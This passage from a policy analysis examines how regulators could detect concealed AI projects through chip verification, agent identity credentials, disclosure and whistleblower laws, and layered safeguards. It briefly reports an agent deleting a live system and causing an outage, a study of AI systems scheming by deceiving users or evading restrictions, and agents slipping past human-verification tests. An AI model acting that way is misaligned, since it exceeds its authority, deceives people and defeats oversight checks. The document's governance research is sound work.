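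*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers deployment as well as training. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others can still work. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, such as taps on the network cables. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

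A network tap, which would record the data entering and leaving a group of servers, could reveal more about use than a fingerprint of the weights. The owner would declare what the servers had been doing, and inspectors would repeat the work declared for randomly chosen moments on a computer that both sides trusted, then compare the results with the recording. If a server had been running different work, the results wouldn't match. In principle, the trusted computer could also sort the requests into broad categories and release only the totals, though deciding what counts as "political strategy" would be as contentious as it is for a provider's monitoring software.

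Baker, Kulp and colleagues say that most of the technology they describe has yet to be built or properly tested. Location checking is the furthest along. Nvidia's 100,000 chips are a real trial of it, but mostly with customers who have no reason to cheat. The signed reports that chips and processors produce about themselves have done worse under attack. In 2025 TEE.fail, a project by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that someone with cheap equipment and physical access to a server could forge them. The owner of a private data centre has this access, so a regulator would need tamper-evident cases, surprise visits, or monitoring devices owned by someone else.

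An inspector who gets inside can check serial numbers, look for undeclared cables, identify the models on the machines and ask for the logs. If the owner kept no logs, the inspector may find very little. A finished training run leaves behind a new model, but a fleet of agents can finish its work and leave the chips unchanged. A regulator would therefore have to require the logs before the work starts, and arrange for someone outside the organisation to hold at least their hashes. It could attach those conditions to a large site's permit, a government contract or the sale of the chips. It cannot impose them in these ways on a foreign state's sealed installation unless the state has agreed to them in a treaty.

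## Records kept by tools, institutions and people

Most AI projects have to change something outside the data centre that runs them. An agent that moves money needs a bank, one that orders DNA needs a laboratory supplier, and one that needs a permit has to apply to a public office. These institutions can keep records whichever model the agent uses and wherever it runs, so their records could cover a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which no provider has a log.

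### Asking agents for identification

Chan and colleagues suggest that the owners of tools and services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. A bank might accept only agents that come from organisations it trusts and whose identifiers show they are allowed to make payments. A code repository could apply the same rule to agents that submit changes to widely used software, and a tax office to agents that file returns.

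Suppose the freight company from the earlier example runs its own agent, and its bank has such a rule. The company first needs a credential, a digital certificate that reveals any tampering. An issuer checks the claims about the agent and signs them. *AgentDID* (2026) describes this step and prints a sample credential, which rates the agent 0.785 out of 1 for planning and tool use but doesn't name an owner. The credential wouldn't help a regulator find the agent's principal, though it might help a customer choose an agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, includes more useful designs, one of which ties each agent's credential to a human or organisational owner. An industry body, the Non-Human Identity Management Group, wants a registry that lists an owner for every identity.

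To pay the insurer, the agent sends its credential with the payment request and signs the request with a secret key. A thief who copied the credential without the key couldn't use it. The payment company Visa introduced a similar system for shopping agents in October 2025, so that online shops could tell them apart from malicious bots. Chan and colleagues don't think every action needs an identifier, but they suggest that some might, such as purchases and requests for computing power above a certain amount.

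The bank then checks the signature, confirms that the agent has authority to make this payment, and stores the identifier with the transaction. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls this "know-your-agent", after the checks banks already run on customers. If the issuer has verified the principal, the bank has a very good record, because it contains a real name and the freight company can't delete it.

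Cancelling a credential is harder than issuing one. If someone steals the key or the agent starts committing fraud, every institution that accepts the credential has to find out quickly that it has been cancelled. Web browsers have had this problem for decades with website security certificates, and they often don't check whether an issuer has cancelled one. A credential that expires after a day limits the damage to a day, but the issuer has to renew it daily for every agent. A self-hosted agent can also keep running after cancellation and use any service that doesn't ask for identification, and its principal can apply for a new credential through a new shell company unless the issuer checks beneficial owners.

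Most of this system doesn't exist yet. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST was still discussing its next steps in November. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that the paper is about how organisations should identify and control agents that can get into their systems. A standard designed for that purpose might not help an outside investigator find an agent's principal. Companies that sell agent software also increasingly issue their own identifiers in their own formats, so a bank might have to understand dozens of formats.

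There is also no widely trusted issuer of agent identifiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Identifiers seem most practical where organisations share rules. Banks, for instance, already belong to payment networks that can set conditions for membership.

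Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify identifiers, inspired by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates. Let's Encrypt is a good model for getting people to adopt a standard, but it would not help find principals, because it checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. Fraudulent websites can therefore get its certificates too. An issuer of agent credentials that worked the same way would produce millions of valid identifiers that aren't linked to any named person or organisation. Checking ownership takes time and money, so it makes sense to require it only for risky actions. Chan and colleagues would give priority to tools such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and to business rather than personal use.

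### Agents that pass as people

An agent can bypass the interfaces built for agents by opening a bank's website in an ordinary browser, typing in a password and clicking "pay", as a person would. Chan and colleagues recognised this weakness in 2024, when agents were still clumsy at such tasks. Bollinger and colleagues report that agents now succeed at more than 95% of structured web tasks in some tests. One of the software engineers they interviewed said that an agent on a home computer leaves the same traces as a human user because it uses the same hardware, browser and network connection.

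Chan and colleagues reply that many users will prefer the official interface for agents because it is faster and more reliable. This is probably true, and it would help a government that wanted statistics on ordinary use, but a principal with something to hide would put up with a slower website. Chan and colleagues also suggest that services could develop better tests to tell people from software, like the picture puzzles known as CAPTCHAs. This suggestion has become less convincing, since agents running a normal browser can get through human-verification systems, as Bollinger and colleagues note, and any new test would have to keep up with every new model.

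Chan and colleagues' best reply is that services could require proof of a person's identity before a high-risk action. The service then doesn't need to know whether the person or software is taking the action. Banks already identify anyone who opens an account, and many companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the genetic sequence. If an agent designed the sequence and filled in the form, the company would still know who had ordered it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might use forged or stolen documents, so a service might want to see the customer in person for the most dangerous orders.

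Identity checks don't reveal AI use if a person carries out the AI's advice. In the earlier example of ministers who want to stay in office, an aide could read an AI's transport plan, phone the bus company and book forty coaches. The aide would give a real name and tell no lies. The bus company's record of the booking would be accurate and could be valuable to the police, but it wouldn't show that an AI was involved.

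Using people as a front becomes difficult when a project needs many separate actions. Someone who takes one action every two minutes for eight hours takes 240 a day. If a fleet of agents needed to take a million actions a day, its principal would have to employ over 4,000 people to take them instead, and some of those people might reveal the arrangement. A fleet that posts comments, trades shares or files legal claims would therefore struggle to avoid a strict identifier rule, while one that spends a month producing a single very good plan could avoid it easily.

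### Making the principal responsible

A law could also require principals to disclose their AI use, whatever model they run and whoever supplies the computers. Chan and colleagues mention rules for businesses above a certain size that use agents. For example, any organisation that ran more than 1,000 agents at once might have to register how many it runs, their general purpose and a responsible person, and keep its logs for several years. The duty would still apply if the organisation moved its agents from a provider to a private server, but a breach would be harder to discover.

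A principal willing to lie can weigh the gain from hiding a project against the fine and the chance of getting caught. If hiding the project is worth $10 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, telling the truth is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $200 million. A shell company can't pay that and can close instead, so the law would also need penalties for the people who run it. Even a prison sentence might not deter someone planning to seize power, because success would put them in charge of the prosecutors.

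Liability rules apply after AI use has harmed someone, so the victim's complaint can start the investigation. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might do this by deceiving customers without the user's knowledge. If the law treated the agent's actions as the user's own, ignorance would be no defence, so the user would have a reason to watch the agent and keep a log.

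The user might also have a reason to destroy a log containing evidence of wrongdoing, unless losing it would put them in a worse position. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, has such a rule for manufacturers, including software makers. If a manufacturer doesn't hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. A similar rule for principals would let a court accept a fraud victim's account of what an agent did if the principal couldn't produce the agent's log.

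Chan and colleagues propose instead that courts reward good record-keeping by taking it into account when deciding how much a principal owes. They point out that American health regulators can already reduce fines for organisations that follow recognised security practices. This would probably appeal to hospitals and banks, which expect to be sued from time to time, but it offers very little to a principal who expects never to be identified.

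Another option is to require organisations to show how they reached a decision. American lenders already have to give rejected applicants the main reasons, whether a person or a computer made the choice. Public bodies could be required to record more, including which AI systems contributed to a decision, what officials asked them and who approved the result. A body that wanted to conceal AI's part in a benefits policy would then have to invent a human explanation and have several officials repeat it to an auditor.

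All this applies only when there is an official decision that has to be explained. A minister can ask a model on a private laptop how to delay an election, read the answer, close the program and write a memo without copying a word. The memo would not show whether the ideas came from a model or a clever friend. A disclosure duty can't create evidence of this private use, though an investigator might find the laptop or a witness who saw the minister using it.

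A disclosure duty would still be useful in such cases because it would make the concealment itself an offence, as American law does with deliberately split cash deposits. Prosecutors could then act against a large unregistered fleet without proving what it was for. Employees would also have a specific breach of the law to report, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report such a breach.

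### Protection for people who speak up

The best-known whistleblower rules written for AI companies are in California's SB 53, which protects staff who warn about catastrophic risks and builds on an older state law that covers every industry. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate, would add federal protection.

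| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who deal with the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California's general law | Employees in any industry, but not contractors | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
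| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | An internal channel or a public authority; in limited cases, the press or public |
| Federal bill | People who work on AI; a version from June 2026 adds contractors | A breach of the law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer or an outside authority |

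SB 53 has a serious gap for anyone concerned with hidden principals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an AI that escapes control, or an AI that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack ordered by a person falls outside the definition, however large it is. An engineer who discovered that the chief executive was using AI to plan a seizure of power would probably have to rely on the older law and show reasonable cause to believe the plan was already illegal.

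The protection also covers few people. Contractors often test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither Californian law protects them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does not cover an investment fund that downloads Kimi and runs it privately, or the fund's staff.

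SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The board gets a quarterly summary, which helps if the problem is a rogue manager but not if it is the board. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes. The threat of an employee's lawsuit is probably a better deterrent, because the company has to prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

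European law protects a much wider group, including people who have only a working relationship with the company. But it generally protects employees only if they have reasonable grounds to think that somebody has breached EU law. The AI Act's log-keeping duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so a recruiter who noticed in 2026 that an employer kept no logs would have no breach of those duties to report. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, which are among the uses Forethought most wants outsiders to know about.

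The federal bill is a better fit because it doesn't require a breach of the law and its standard doesn't depend on who is directing the AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call it the strongest current proposal. They note that federal employees have worked under the same "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gives the protections their best chance of a vote.

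The law may also have to overcome private contracts. Sayidali and colleagues report that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, confidentiality and severance agreements still discourage current and former staff from coming forward.

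Congress could also reduce protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, the plan might suspend parts of SB 53, which would make the strength of any federal replacement very important.

### When there are fewer people to notice

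Whistleblower laws encourage people to speak, but only people who know about a project can report it. Suppose 200 employees know about an illegal project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

Better legal protection might raise each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 10%. With five people, the chance of at least one report would then be 41%, which is a big improvement but still less than half the chance with the larger staff. The chance could be lower, since a principal who needs only five people can choose the most loyal ones. This is why Forethought worries that AI removes the employees who would have given a plot away.

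The remaining staff may also notice less. Several experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that people check an AI's work less carefully once it has proved useful, and gradually lose track of what it has done. The paper gives the example of a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. While doing a routine task, the agent decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon still employed many engineers, but the paper says they had let agents release code without review.

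A regulator could require several named people from different departments to approve each high-stakes project and understand what it is for. This would bring back some of the lost witnesses but slow the work. Technicians and electricians would also remain at a large data centre for some time, although they could report that it was busy but not what it was doing.

People outside the organisation are harder for a principal to replace. Bollinger and colleagues observe that if somebody runs an agent locally, a complaint from a person who dealt with it may be the only visible record that anything happened. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but no government or company has committed to investigating them. By contrast, a bank clerk who suspects money laundering can send a report to an authority whose job is to read it. An equivalent office for suspicious AI activity would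 be fairly cheap to set up and could receive reports from shops, insurers and landlords as well as employees.

### Traces visible from outside

Bollinger and colleagues also examined whether outsiders could detect AI activity from public information, without anybody's cooperation. They were looking for AI systems that had escaped human control, so their results apply only partly to human principals. An escaped agent has to find its own computers and money, whereas a principal can supply both and tell the agent to keep quiet. The paper found that the available traces depend heavily on where the agent and its model run:

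| Where the agent runs | Outward traces the paper found | Likely value for finding a hidden principal |
|---|---|---|
| In an organisation's own cloud system | Badly configured dashboards, exposed log files, staff using unapproved AI tools | Good, but only after a mistake |
| Inside a vendor's product | The vendor's security record, published lists of software components | Low: they describe the product, not its customers |
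| On a local machine, using a provider's model | Network lookups and connections to the provider | Moderate: they suggest AI use, not its purpose |
| Entirely on local hardware | Flaws in published code, data leaked by mistake | Very low |

The third row covers connections to large AI providers, which the experts considered the most reliable lead. These connections are now so common among ordinary programmers that only an unusual volume or time of day stands out. An outsider would also need network data that isn't public. One interviewee, who had spent years trying to automate the detection of abnormal server behaviour, said, "we never really succeeded at that".

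The paper rates transcripts that users publish among its most useful sources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined over 183,000 of them from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents of AI systems scheming, for instance by deceiving users or getting around restrictions. That is an impressive result for research on AI behaviour, but people running a secret project won't publish their transcripts. Round-the-clock activity is also weak evidence, because an agent can easily imitate office hours.

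Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings look more promising. Bollinger and colleagues consider them easy to obtain and moderately useful for spotting an institution whose AI has begun to drift from its orders. They may be more useful for finding ordinary human principals, who still have to buy things and hire people. For example, Reuters found Shenzhen University's cloud rental in a public tender. Job advertisements can also reveal that a small company is building a large computing team. Investigators can compare these records with decades of earlier ones. But private shell companies publish far less, and governments can classify contracts.

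Security teams usually don't record whether an attacker used AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. As a result, nobody has enough cases to test which signs of AI activity are reliable. Adding a question to the incident form would take little effort and would start to fill this gap, although the people answering it would sometimes have to guess.

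## Combining safeguards: coverage, displacement and privacy

Every recording point described so far misses some projects. A regulator that combines records from several of them might still find most concealed projects, since a project that escapes one may turn up in another. AI companies already protect their models by combining imperfect safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another.

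### How much three layers notice

Suppose that account monitoring by providers detects 50% of concealed projects, ownership checks by cloud companies detect 40%, and bank reports detect 30%. If the safeguards are independent, a project that escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the next. All three miss 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21 of the projects, so together they detect 79%.

If every project that escapes account monitoring also escapes the other two checks, those checks add nothing and the total stays at 50%. The total can be higher than 79% if the checks tend to catch different kinds of projects. For example, a chip registry is most likely to reveal a huge installation, while a DNA supplier's customer check could catch a project that runs on one server.

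Real layers probably overlap in part. Suppose 30 of 100 projects have a false identity good enough to pass all three checks, and the layers work independently on the other 70. To keep their overall rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the layers must detect about 71%, 57% and 43% of those 70. About five of the 70 then escape, along with the 30, so the layers together detect about 65% of all projects. Someone who tested each layer separately would get the same three rates as before and might still expect a combined rate of 79%.

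A regulator can't reliably estimate this overlap from the cases it has already found. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose one layer finds 50 projects, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The same method gives a total of 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100 projects, which is correct if the layers are independent. But if there are still 100 projects and the second layer finds only ones that the first has also found, all 40 are on both lists and the method gives 50. The regulator would conclude that it had found every project when it had missed half.

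A better test would be for auditors to run harmless mock projects under false names, with the agreement of a few senior people at each company, and record which safeguards detected each one. The test would cover only the evasion methods the auditors had thought of, but they would know the total number of projects and could calculate the share each safeguard detected.

### Weaknesses that several layers share

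A false or borrowed identity can defeat several safeguards at once. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Someone paid to verify with their own face and passport on another person's behalf could pass both checks, and perhaps similar ones at a cloud company, a bank and an issuer of agent identifiers. All five records would then show the same wrong name, and an investigator might take the match as confirmation.

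OpenAI limits business customers to verifying one organisation per identity document every 90 days, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). One passport can therefore verify about four organisations a year at OpenAI, but the rule doesn't stop its holder from verifying others with a different AI company in the same week.

Other weaknesses affect different groups of layers:

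| Shared weakness | Layers that may fail together | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing false identity | Account checks at providers and cloud companies, bank records, agent identifiers | Volume of use, creditors' claims, staff who know the real principal |
| Private hardware | Provider logs, monitors that compare accounts, reseller contracts | Chip purchases, electricity use, records at banks and suppliers |
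| An executive who controls the records | Usage logs, chip inventories, internal reviews | The power company's readings, hashes held outside, whistleblowers |
| A state that controls the inspectors | Domestic registers, utilities, banks and auditors | Foreign suppliers' records, satellite images, intelligence |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing inference and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Adding more mechanisms with that weakness would make the system look more thorough without making such a state easier to catch. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, based on evidence from four vendors. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and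 differing by one step on a four-step scale on the other two.

### When a stricter rule finds fewer projects

The calculations above assume that principals keep using the same kind of service, but stricter rules for one kind give them a reason to move to another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives use into places where outsiders can see less of it.

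An illustrative example shows how this can cancel out the benefit of a better check. Of 100 concealed projects, 80 use recorded services, where somebody notices 30% of them, and 20 use private models, where somebody notices 5%. A stricter rule raises the first rate to 50% but persuades 40 projects to switch to private models:

| | On recorded services | On private models | Total noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
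| Before the rule | 24 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 25 |
| After the rule | 20 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 23 |

The better check notices a larger share of a smaller group. The share of the 80 projects that can leave before the rule does more harm than good is:

(new rate − old rate) ÷ (new rate − private rate) = (50 − 30) ÷ (50 − 5) ≈ 44%

That is about 36 projects. If the stricter rule raised detection only from 30% to 35%, the break-even share would be 17%, so a rule that irritates many people and catches few extra projects is especially likely to backfire. If detection of private projects rose from 5% to 15%, perhaps because of a chip registry, the break-even share for the original rule would rise to 57%. Better evidence about private hardware therefore makes it safer to be strict with providers.

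Some principals will also abandon their projects. Suppose that ten of the 40 that leave do so and the other 30 go private. The regulator would notice 22 or 23 projects, fewer than before, but the number that nobody notices would also fall, from 75 to about 68. A regulator that judged the rule only by the number of projects it detected would wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

How many users leave depends on who they are. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight release, points out that even safeguards a skilled user can remove may deter opportunists. Whether they are worth having depends on how much opportunistic misuse they prevent and how much they hinder defenders. Record-keeping should have similar effects. An opportunist may give up when asked for a passport, but a well-funded group can buy servers and accept a model a few months behind the best closed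 ones. The projects that worry Forethought most may therefore also be the most likely to leave.

### What happened after stricter rules elsewhere

**Bank secrecy** has the longest record. During the financial crisis, the G20 countries made tax havens sign treaties to exchange bank information on request. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) found in *The end of bank secrecy?* that tax evaders mostly moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their home country, instead of bringing the money home.

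The Common Reporting Standard, which countries began to adopt in 2016, worked much better. Banks in participating countries report foreigners' accounts every year, and the information goes automatically to the owner's tax authority. By 2022 it covered 118 tax administrations. Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, reports that it may have closed about 70% of the gap in Denmark between the offshore wealth people should have declared and what they did declare. The amount of money returning home rose by up to 73% where havens enforced the standard strongly, but researchers found no response where enforcement was weak.

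Some of the money went into property, which the standard didn't cover. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025) found this shift in British records of purchases by foreign companies. Parrinello puts the amount at about $45 billion, or 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016. An earlier version of the research, *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), estimated that 24% to 27% of the money that left went into property worldwide. These are shares of the money that left, not of all hidden wealth, so they can't be compared directly with the 44% above.

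The finance example suggests that fewer people avoid a rule that covers almost every alternative than one with obvious gaps. Such coverage is harder to achieve with AI because a model on private hardware, like a house in London, falls outside the main rule, though it still leaves some record elsewhere. The house is still there ten years later, when tax authorities have started exchanging property records, but a finished AI project may leave nothing to find.

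**Online age checks** offer the best measurement of how individuals respond. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography sites to verify users' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, instead blocked access in most of those states, while some big competitors ignored the law. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked about 550,000 internet users. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites before the laws, 50 were already on sites that never complied. People kept spending another 30 on blocked sites through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), moved 10 to noncompliant sites, and gave up the remaining 10.

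So people got around the law for 40 of the 50 hours it affected. That 80% is far above the break-even share in the AI example, but getting around an age check is much easier than moving an AI project. A VPN costs a few dollars a month and a rival site takes one click to reach, while a private copy of a leading open model needs expensive servers. The study also measures the response to a complete block, because Pornhub didn't offer most of these users an age check. Its panel contained only adults and couldn't record private browsing.

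Searches changed in the same directions. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Ross et al.) used Google data and found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for its noncompliant rival had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Search data can show that people looked for a way around the laws, but not how long they used it.

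The VPN users resemble customers of an AI relay more than people who run models privately, because they stayed on the same service. It could still record what they did, but under the wrong location. A regulator should therefore distinguish rules that push people into false accounts, where a record of the content may still exist, from rules that push them off recorded services.

Whether displacement makes users harder to monitor depends on where they go. After police dismantled Sky, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, in March 2021, active users of a rival, ANOM, rose from 3,000 to about 9,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021). The FBI secretly ran ANOM and was reading the messages, so users who moved there became easier to watch. The figures don't show what share of Sky's customers did so.

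Police can't count on this happening repeatedly. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service* reports that, after several such takedowns, criminals have spread out across less established and custom-built tools. The comparison with AI works for relays, whose customers already trust strangers with their prompts, but not for downloaded models, because someone who runs one offline sends no messages through anybody's service.

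Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023, creating a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that searches for VPNs jumped, as did use of Tor bridges (unlisted entry points to a network that hides where users are). Programmers' output recovered fairly quickly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) still found effects on output despite the workarounds, and noted that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices. Displacement was therefore incomplete, and employers' rules seem to have limited it. But the block was short, and open models were a much poorer substitute in 2023 than they are now.

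The evidence from 2026 is weaker. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on the aggregator OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The American government restricted leading models only in June, so the restrictions can't explain most of the fall. Price is a more likely cause. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that some American companies moved work to Chinese models to save money, and that use of both open and closed models grew. OpenRouter is also an intermediary, so it could keep records of its customers whichever model they chose.

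Gomes cites a survey by the research company Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that bans are hard to enforce, but the figure combines suspicion with evidence and doesn't measure how much people used those tools before the bans. Because the tools were public, their providers could have kept logs that the employers never saw.

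### Lawful users who leave

Identity checks also drive away people with nothing to conceal. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models* (June 2026), the developer Marble described giving up Claude because of its new identity checks, despite expecting to be less productive in the short term. Marble already knew how to run open models, but the software was difficult enough to put off even some of the enthusiasts that Lee and colleagues studied.

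If many lawful users do leave, concealed projects become harder to find. Suppose that 1,000 lawful users and 20 concealed projects run large private models. About one installation in 50 is worth investigating. If a stricter rule raises the numbers to 10,000 lawful users and 60 concealed projects, the share falls to about one in 170. The 5% detection rate for private models in the earlier example might then fall too, which would make the stricter rule look even worse.

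Gomes suggests offering supervised cloud services with subsidised access, so that fewer people have a reason to leave. This could keep many hospitals, universities and small companies on recorded services. Gomes accepts that people trying to escape oversight would still go elsewhere. The subsidy would make them easier to find by keeping the group of private users small.

### Watching ordinary users

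The most serious objection to layered records is that they would thoroughly capture the activity of people who aren't trying to hide it. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents do much of what people used to do themselves, information about the agents is practically information about their users. An agent that books a medical appointment, drafts a letter to a divorce lawyer and donates to a political party leaves a record of all three in one place. Chan and colleagues also say that because a few companies own most cloud computing, monitoring those companies' customers would amount to monitoring "much of society".

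Ansari adds that monitoring inference raises greater privacy concerns than monitoring training. A report on a training run describes one company's project, while monitoring individual requests may reveal private details about everyone who sends one. People who know their questions are monitored may also stop asking about an illness or an abusive employer. That harm would occur even if the monitor raised no false alarms and no official misused the records.

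One way to protect privacy is to apply the duties only to very large projects or dangerous actions. In the earlier example, a reporting threshold left 20,000 customers to check. Even if one provider with 10 million accounts served them all, the register would leave out 99.8% of its accounts. Someone asking about an illness would never be in it, but neither would the ministers' small project. A regulator could add duties for particular actions, such as ordering dangerous DNA, but it couldn't reasonably add one for asking about election law.

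The second reply is to restrict who may read the records and in how much detail. Chan and colleagues describe several levels of access:

- **Totals only.** Researchers and the public could see how many agents work in finance, for example. Differential privacy, a method that adds a small amount of random noise to the totals, makes it hard to tell whether any one person is included.
- **Records without names.** Analysts could look for unusual patterns without knowing whose they were.
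- **Named records.** An investigator would have to show a compelling need for specific records, and an independent adjudicator could decide whether to release them.

These limits protect people better than a promise not to misuse a complete database, but a few details about an agent's errands may still identify its user, even without a name. The adjudicator could also begin approving every request. Publishing the number of requests and refusals would help outsiders notice this. So would telling people after an investigator has read their records, unless a court orders a delay.

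Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. A trust could resist a government or company that wanted to search the data without a specific suspicion. But it would have to answer lawful court orders quickly, or concealed projects could finish while its members were still debating.

### Power for whoever holds the records

Records of AI use can be a source of power. A government that could read the opposition's requests would know its strategy before voters did, and a dominant provider could learn which start-ups were about to compete with it. Usage transparency is meant partly to stop a small group from gaining such advantages, so a badly designed register could create the danger it was meant to reduce. The register would also attract thieves, and Chan and colleagues note that the companies holding such data might have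 poor security.

Identifier rules could concentrate power in another way. If banks and shops served only agents from certified providers, people would have to use those providers, even ones that kept excessive logs or worked badly in a minority language. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting identifiers to high-risk tools and funding open-source software that would let people who run their own agents obtain identifiers. They also suggest starting with voluntary standards to learn where the measures are useful before making them law. This is sensible for ordinary commerce, but a principal who wants to hide has no reason to join a voluntary standard.

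Dividing the records among separate organisations is another protection. Providers could hold the content, a public authority could hold the names of large customers, and a court could decide when to join the two. An official who wanted to spy on a rival would then need help from people in other organisations. But this slows down honest investigators, and it gives little protection in a country where the same leader controls the authority and the court. A regulator in such a country might do less harm if the records contained less information.

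### Small firms and the records of the compliant

Compliance costs take up a larger share of revenue at small companies than at large ones. If checking customers and keeping logs costs $50,000 a year, that is 10% of a $500,000 revenue but 0.01% of $500 million. Huxiu describes how identity checks have raised the barrier for developers, while business subscribers are so far exempt from the new consumer rules. Users who don't verify their identity may have to settle for a limited service or a weaker local model.

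Exempting small firms would reduce the burden, but the exemption needs a rule about common ownership, or someone could split a large project among exempt companies. Passing the reporting duty down to small firms is also risky. Parrinello describes an Isle of Man bank that, under the Common Reporting Standard, didn't have to report 81% of the wealth held there by residents of participating countries. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and other smaller firms, some of which the account holders controlled. Parrinello would make banks report all the accounts they maintain, since they already collect much of the information to prevent money laundering.

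For AI, the equivalent would be to put most duties on large cloud companies and providers, which have the staff and already keep billing records. Small resellers would have less paperwork, and the records would probably be better. But the largest companies would also gain more information and more influence over who can use AI, which would make strict limits on access to the records more important.

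Even well-kept records may describe the wrong people. Tax authorities that shared figures with the EU Tax Observatory could match 82% to 96% of the accounts held directly by individuals to a taxpayer. For passive companies, which mainly hold investments, Denmark and Britain could match only 60% to their true owners. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. The records were therefore least reliable for accounts that held much of the wealth. An AI register could likewise describe universities accurately but fail to identify who owns a shell company.

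This objection is strong against using a register as a list of suspects, but weaker if the regulator can compare the register with chip sales, electricity readings or bank records that the companies didn't supply themselves. When most large users have declared their agents, a company that has bought 3,000 accelerators and declared no agents stands out, and the honest entries let the regulator rule out thousands of other buyers.
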